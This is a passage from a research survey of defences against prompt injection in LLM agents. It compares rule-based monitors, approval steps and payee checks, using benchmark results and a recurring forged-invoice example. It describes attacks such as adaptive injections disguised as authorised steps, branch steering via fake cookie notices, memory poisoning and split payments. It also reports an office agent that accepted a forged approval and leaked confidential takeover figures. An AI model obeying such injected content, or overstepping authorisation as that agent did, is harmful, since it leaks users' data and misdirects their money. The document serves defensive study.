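3. An automated solver compares the old rules *P* with the proposed rules *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change is a narrowing when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and Progent applies it automatically.
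4. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The new payment rule is one, so Progent asks the user.

The small print might fool both the agent and the model that writes the rules. But a rule allowing email to an outside address would also expand the agent's permissions, so it can't take effect unless the approver accepts it.

The account number is again the harder case. If the first rules had allowed a payment to any account, limiting them to the criminal's account would count as a narrowing, and the payment would go through without a person's approval. Progent checks a call's arguments but, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, not where they came from. Its approvals are also looser than approvals of single actions, because each covers a rule that may allow more than one payment.

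#### Whose words are in the photo

Both designs trust the user's request, but a photo the user took and attached to it can contain words somebody else wrote. Narisetty and colleagues warn that if a user is tricked into pasting untrusted text, the labels are wrong from the start. The labels would also be wrong if the software treated the user's attachments as part of the request.

A label of "untrusted" may also be too crude. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who have a legitimate part in the task from those whose content the agent merely comes across. A supplier may set the amount on its own invoice, but the sender of an unrelated email may not change it. To treat these cases differently, a monitor would need information on whose content it is and what that person is entitled to decide.

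### What the tests found

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the injections CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, although it used nearly three times as many tokens. The CaMeL paper also showed that information could still leak indirectly, for example through an error that the attacker triggers.

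AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and predictable. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) also tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which the right next step often depends on what the agent finds. CaMeL again let no attack through, but it completed none of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 35% of them under attack. The METAPI researchers used three other benchmarks and adaptive attacks, and likewise found no defence, including CaMeL, that was consistently both secure and useful.

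FIDES showed a similar trade-off on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent built on GPT-4o carried out 152 injections, while FIDES carried out none with its rule checks on and 21 with them off. But without an attack, FIDES completed only 53% of the banking tasks, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the integrity rule forbids. Paying an invoice is one such task. A person could approve these tasks, but each would add another approval request.

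#### How much of Progent's protection came from approval

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on how well the agent completed tasks. In that test, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a person would not have had to review them often.

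The 1.0% rate is encouraging, but it isn't evidence for the guarantee. If Progent approves every expansion, the solver no longer prevents anything, and the result depends on the rule-writing model not being fooled. The first rules alone, written before the agent had read anything, brought the rate down to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from limiting the agent to what the user's request seemed to need. The person removed the last percentage point, but the studies of approval fatigue suggest that ordinary users would review rules less carefully.

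#### The June 2026 reproduction

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They also tried an adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step so that the rule-writing model would allow it. The table gives averages over three runs, with task completion measured under attack.

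| Application | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, whereas adaptive attacks had broken most of the filters and trained models that Nasr and colleagues tested. Narisetty and colleagues caution that the low rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tested one defence with one handmade attack, and the disguise may have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. They ran only eight user tasks per application, left out AgentDojo's travel tasks because the small model got stuck in them, and did not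 try attacks that use only actions the rules already allow.

Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the workspace application, it halved the number of completed tasks. It had no successful attacks to prevent there, because the small model didn't follow the injections even without it. A stronger rule-writing model would probably reduce task completion less, as GPT-4o did in the original test.

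Aljumaily and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a monitor works after the model has been deceived. They tested their strict monitor with two small Qwen models, running 156 attack trials on each with attacks fixed in advance. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, but the monitor let an unauthorised action through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The monitor's design also mattered a great deal. Of 33 ways of writing a malicious call, a simple check of the arguments would have allowed 18, a more careful check 6, and the strict monitor 1.

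### Checking each action with a model's help

Fixed rules block many harmless actions, so some systems use them for clear cases and leave the rest to a model. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), a planning model lists the expected actions using only the user's words. PlanGuard allows any action that matches the list exactly and blocks any tool that isn't on it. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless.

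Gong and Deng told their test agent to obey any command it found. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without a defence and never with PlanGuard. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% to 38% of harmless actions. Adding the extra model cut that rate to 1.49% overall. However, that model receives the agent's reasoning, which a hidden instruction may have shaped. With the forged invoice, a payment would be on the list but the account number would not, so the decision would fall to the extra model, which has no means of checking the number.

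ActGuard, built by Wang, Gu and colleagues, has the agent predict at each step which tools it may need next, rather than follow a fixed plan. Before an action runs, ActGuard looks for the outside text that led the agent to choose an unexpected tool or supplied the action's arguments. If another model judges that text malicious, ActGuard hides it and the agent tries again. On AgentDyn, this cut attack success from 51% to 2%, and the agent completed 48% of tasks under attack, more than without a defence.

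That is a much better balance than CaMeL's on the same tasks, but without CaMeL's guarantee. The judging model reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to deceive it too. Two adaptive attacks, including one that told this model to call the text harmless, did not raise the attack success rate. Neither ActGuard nor PlanGuard involves a person in these tests, although a system could use the same checks to decide when to involve one.

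### When the content is a screenshot or a sound

All of these tests used text and tools with named arguments. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle agents that work through a graphical interface. A tool that fetches an email can label the sender and the body separately, but a screenshot is one picture that may contain a bank's page, a stranger's message and an advertisement. The monitor could label the whole picture untrusted, but the integrity rule would then require approval for every consequential click.

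#### Planning without seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a computer through screenshots. Because the planning model can't see the screen, its plans have to cover everything that might appear there. They averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected version completed 57% with five attempts per task and 28% with one.

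A hidden instruction can't add a step to such a plan, but it can affect which of the prepared steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. They left out CaMeL's rules about the origin of values because those rules depend on knowing what an action does, and a click can have any effect.

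*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 74 attack set-ups. An ordinary agent failed 90.5% of the time, and the screenshot version of CaMeL failed 87.8% of the time. Separating the planner from the screen therefore gave almost no protection against branch steering attacks.

#### Checking what the click sends

The same researchers built COBRA, which checks the web request a click produces rather than the click itself. A request can name the operation, such as approving a loan, and its details. The planning model sets limits on these requests before any model looks at the screen. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the researchers' benchmark and kept 97% of the success rate that the screenshot version of CaMeL had on harmless tasks.

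If a task needs an important value that only untrusted content could supply, COBRA prompts the user for it during planning, before the content can influence the request. It did this in 20 of 22 such cases. In a further test of 11 tasks, COBRA completed 10 when a simulated user typed in the missing value, and no attack succeeded. When the user instead told it to use the value on file, it stopped safely every time but completed none of the tasks.

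Typing in an account number, like copying a login code, is hard to do by accident. It would protect against the forged invoice if the user took the number from their own records, but a user who copied it from the invoice would still send the money to the criminal.

The perfect score warrants some caution because the researchers designed the benchmark around COBRA's own protections. A language model writes the limits, and in a check of 30 cases it made one set too strict and one too loose. COBRA also needs a description of what each website's requests do. On another benchmark, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without these descriptions, and none succeeded with them. If a checkout request doesn't include the total, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where it can't reliably tell the shop's price from one in an advertisement.

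*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) attaches a label to text when software extracts it from an image, and protects the label cryptographically as the text passes between agents. The label shows that the text came from an image, but not who wrote it.

#### Sound

No one appears to have run a comparable test of a rule-based monitor on sound. A recording supplied by the user is simpler to handle because the software can label all of it untrusted. Live speech is harder because the microphone picks up the user's commands together with anything a stranger plays nearby, and the software would have to work out which words are the user's before it could apply the integrity rule. The voice detector that Liu and colleagues built attempts something similar, but it missed some attacks and often raised false alarms when several people were talking. For now, a monitor for a voice agent would do better to treat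 all audio as untrusted and ask for confirmation of consequential actions on a screen that the agent can't operate.

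## Harm that passes no confirmation

Rules and approval screens check actions, so they don't catch an agent that takes no action but gives its user a false answer. This is the simplest counterexample to the fourth premise, that every harmful effect passes through such a check.

### Answers that mislead the user

When a user asks a voice agent about a recording, hidden audio can make the agent state something false or recommend a phishing site. The agent calls no tool, so the user has no action to approve. When Chen and colleagues sent their AudioHijack recordings to commercial voice agents, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal repeated the attacker's false information in 83% of trials and gave out the phishing link in 67%. Both rates were lower on the two Mistral agents. As in the tests of tool misuse, the researchers had preselected the clips, so these rates are probably somewhat high.

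Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on actions do not prevent this kind of harm, and they expect the problem to grow as people act on more text that agents write. CaMeL's designers explicitly left it out of their goals.

The check gives only limited protection against false answers. The best argument for it is that a false answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, and if the user then asks the agent to make a payment, the check still applies to that payment. But by then the user wants the payment and will probably approve it. Many people will also act without the agent, for example by opening the link themselves.

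Checking the answer against a source that the attacker doesn't control works better. In Zscaler's test with the imitation DeBank site, no model was fooled once it had the genuine site for comparison. The check takes extra work, so it is more practical for a security warning or a change in payment details than for every sentence of a summary.

### Actions the rules allow without asking

Asking users to approve every search and page visit would produce far too many approval requests, so many systems let agents read freely. But reading can send information out, because a request for a web page goes to whoever runs the site. *Silent Egress* (2026) examined network traffic instead of agents' answers and found private information could leave through tool calls without any sign in the answer. *Takedown* (2025), a security study of coding agents, found an agent that fetched web pages without asking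 the user, even though its input included the contents of the user's open files.

Models seem to put little private data into searches when nobody is attacking them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualLeakBench*, gave four commercial models images such as screenshots and forms that contained invented personal details. Those details appeared in only 2 of 200 searches. However, the images did not instruct the models to leak anything, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave under attack.

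Stricter rules can sometimes close these gaps. Kodathala and colleagues tested an attack that split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack always succeeded when their gateway checked each payment separately, and never when the gateway also limited the total. Leaks are harder to prevent with rules. Of the seven rule-based systems that Narisetty and colleagues compared, four only partly protected confidentiality.

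Some actions are harmful only because of who asked for them. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Clawith, an office application with several agents. An ordinary member of a group chat asked the group's agent for figures from a confidential memo about a company takeover. The agent refused and looked for a manager who could authorise the request, but found none. The member then pasted in a statement of approval, supposedly from the project lead, and the agent accepted it. The agent got the figures from a second agent, without mentioning who wanted them, and posted them in the group chat.

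The application allowed the two agents to exchange messages, so nothing stopped the request. The attacker wrote directly to the agent in this case, but a forged approval in an email would raise the same problem. Contacting the project lead through a known account, as in a call-back, would probably have exposed the lie.

### Notes that affect later sessions

Many agents save notes to continue a task or remember the user's preferences. Untrusted content that gets into a note can influence the agent long after the original page or picture is gone. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks whose only immediate action is to write a false memory, which can then affect how the agent handles files, runs code or uses tools in later sessions.

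Models often copy text from images into their notes. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to save useful details from the images, they saved the invented personal details 86.3% of the time. A second set of images contained harmful requests, which the models copied 86.8% of the time. A warning in the models' instructions reduced these rates to 3.0% and 52.0%. For personal details, most of the improvement came from models no longer saving anything, which also made them less useful.

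The study measured copying, and a copied instruction does no harm unless the agent later follows it. Whether the agent does so depends partly on how the software stores and retrieves notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents over several sessions, found that such attacks succeeded substantially more often against some memory systems than others. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing injection defences cover these attacks only partly.

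An approval step could cover memory too, but only if the rules require approval for memory writes. Kodathala and colleagues tested a scenario in which the rules let the agent write to memory if it claimed that the user had asked it to. The attack succeeded with every form of approval, because nobody was asked to approve the write. The researchers advise against using such a claim to decide whether to ask for approval.

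Even if a planted note gets into the agent's memory, a later action based on it may still need approval. If the note makes the agent email a stranger next week, the approval card will name the stranger. This protection is weaker when the note contains a false fact. A month later, a wrong account number for a supplier might look like the user's own record. A monitor can guard against this by keeping the untrusted label on saved text. Narisetty and colleagues recommend treating memory this way, but note that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

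### An invoice with a false account number

The photographed invoice from Harlow Printing is a harder case, even without the hidden instruction. Suppose a criminal has replaced only the account number. The user asks the agent to pay, and the agent correctly reads the €2,400 and the account number from the photo. The approval request arrives on a phone the agent can't reach and shows the payment accurately. The user approves it, and exactly that payment runs, sending the money to the criminal.

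Asking the user to approve the payment was the wrong check, because the user does want to pay Harlow Printing, and only Harlow Printing can confirm that the account is its own. A call-back to the company fits this case, as it does with a forged supplier email.

Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this, in which untrusted content has to determine the action, the "deepest open problem" for rule-based defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives another example, in which a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction to the total makes the agent send the colleague the wrong amount. The user might notice, but only if they remember what the dinner cost.

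#### When the user can see the mistake

Some false payments are easier to catch. In another *GreyZone* test, Zhou and colleagues used a banking assistant and an invoice from Contoso. An attacker had added a note meant to redirect the payment to Alice. In one run, the assistant chose Alice as the payee and then asked the user to confirm. A user who expected to pay Contoso would have had a good chance of noticing.

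Automated attack tools never completed a payment in 12 runs of this scenario. But the assistant's request for confirmation got no reply, so the test didn't measure how often users would have approved. The result supports having a confirmation step, but it doesn't help with an invoice that has the right name and the wrong account.

#### When a fixed rule can help

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into fixed checks on tool calls, and it is the strongest reply to the invoice case. One of the system's rules blocks a transfer unless the user has named the recipient or the account already has a record of them. In an AgentDojo test, the user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the file contained an instruction to send money somewhere else. The agent tried to, but the rule blocked the transfer. The rule also blocked a $0 transfer whose subject line contained the user's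 private data, because the recipient was unknown.

The same rule would stop a payment to the criminal's account on the Harlow Printing invoice. It would also stop the first payment to any new supplier, and any payment after a supplier had really changed banks. As with COBRA, asking the user for the account number doesn't help if they copy it from the invoice. The rule is therefore most useful as a signal to call the supplier. The rule also needs a list of known recipients that the agent can't change, since a false entry would make the criminal's account look like a known recipient.

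*A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, discusses an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's account number. It suggests, among other safeguards, that a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts, but acknowledges that employees can't be relied on to check invoice details at scale. A person who only compares the approval card with the altered invoice will find that the two match.

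### Checking the name on the account

Banks can answer part of the question automatically with a payee-name check, such as Britain's confirmation of payee. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) explains that when the Polish bank holds the receiving account, it tells the payer's bank whether the name is a match, a close match or no match. For a close match, it also provides the account holder's full name. The payer still decides whether to pay.

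These checks are now common in Europe. Britain's service began in 2020 (Crawford, 2025, *Learnings from Europe's Fight Against Payment Fraud*), and the Payment Systems Regulator reports that it covers more than 99% of transactions through Faster Payments and CHAPS, two British payment systems. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires payment providers to offer the check before the payer authorises a transfer. This requirement has applied since October 9, 2025, according to Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht in *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*. Payers who are not consumers may waive the check, so some of the businesses that criminals target with false invoices could go without it.

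The US Federal Reserve introduced a name-checking tool for banks in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). PYMNTS also reports that checks are moving into the software businesses use to start payments. This could suit agents, because the software could run the check itself and show the result on the approval card. No published study appears to have tested this with an agent.

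The table compares three ways of catching a false invoice, on the assumption that the criminal's account is in another name and that the person calling the supplier reads out all the details.

| What is wrong | What the approval card shows | Payee-name check | Call to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the account number | The expected name and amount | No match | "That isn't our account" |
| The payee's name and account number | An unexpected name | Match | "That isn't our account" |
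| Only the amount | An amount the user may not recognise as wrong | Match | "We charged less than that" |
| The supplier is dishonest | The expected name and amount | Match | "Yes, that's correct" |

In the second row, the check finds a match because the name and the account both belong to the criminal. The name should come from the user's own records, not from the invoice. Even then, a match shows only that the account is in the expected name, not that the supplier issued the invoice or that the amount is right.

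#### How well name checks work

The evidence that these checks reduce fraud is favourable but limited. The British regulator calls the service a significant success. Vixio reports that an earlier review by the regulator found the service had reduced accidental misdirected payments and prevented a larger rise in scams, but would not be enough alone. The fall in British invoice scams is consistent with this, although other measures may have contributed. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covered reimbursement and the publication of fraud data, but not the name check.

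False alarms are a likely weakness. According to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*, a major French provider reported that 80% of 180 million checks in the first month produced a match or partial match, which leaves about 36 million that did not. Some of these may have been technical failures, and the rate may have improved since, but very few can have been fraud.

If one payment in 100,000 goes to a criminal's account, and the check flags all of those payments along with 20% of honest ones, only about one warning in 20,000 concerns a fraud. IBS Intelligence reports that the security researcher Steven Murdoch has warned of "warning fatigue" from these checks. Payment software could reduce the problem by asking for a call-back only when a known supplier's account has changed and the name doesn't match.

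### Checking where content came from

A signature can be evidence of where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed information to pictures, recordings and other media. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, this information describes the file's origin, any edits and any use of AI, and some cameras add it automatically. But the standard is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the information, so a file without it may still be genuine.

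A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signed information is true. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that software can detect changes to that information and to certain parts of the file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) states that a signature links the information to a particular key but doesn't make it true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that signed statements about a file's origin "may not be accurate".

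If the user's phone signed the photo of the altered invoice, the signed information could correctly show which device took the photo and when, even though the account number on the paper was false. A digital invoice signed by Harlow Printing would be more useful, because the signature would reveal any later change to the number. The payment software would need to have the company's real public key beforehand, just as a call-back needs the real phone number.

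#### Whether the source is entitled to make the claim

An agent that knows the source of a claim can still be misled if it believes whatever the source says. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked an agent to choose between two software packages in a public registry. One publisher's description falsely claimed that the competing package was no longer being developed. The description contained no instruction, and an approval card would have correctly named the package the agent was about to install.

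In the main test, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, it still did so in 69, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words made no difference. Other models ranged from never choosing the attacker's package to almost always choosing it.

Louck and colleagues then built a check on whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim. A publisher may describe its own package, but it has no authority to say that a competitor's package has been abandoned. The registry already records who owns each package, so the check doesn't have to determine whether the claim is true. It stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and changed none of 348 honest choices. On 13 further agents, removing the flagged sentences cut the attack success rate from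 50.7% to 10.3%.

This is the closest published example of an agent system that checks a claim against its source, but it accepts anything a publisher claims about its own package. It also depends on the registry recording who wrote each description. Harlow Printing is entitled to state its own account number, so the forged invoice would pass if the software treated the name at the top as proof of who wrote it. A paper invoice has no publisher account behind it, so the user would still need to phone Harlow Printing.
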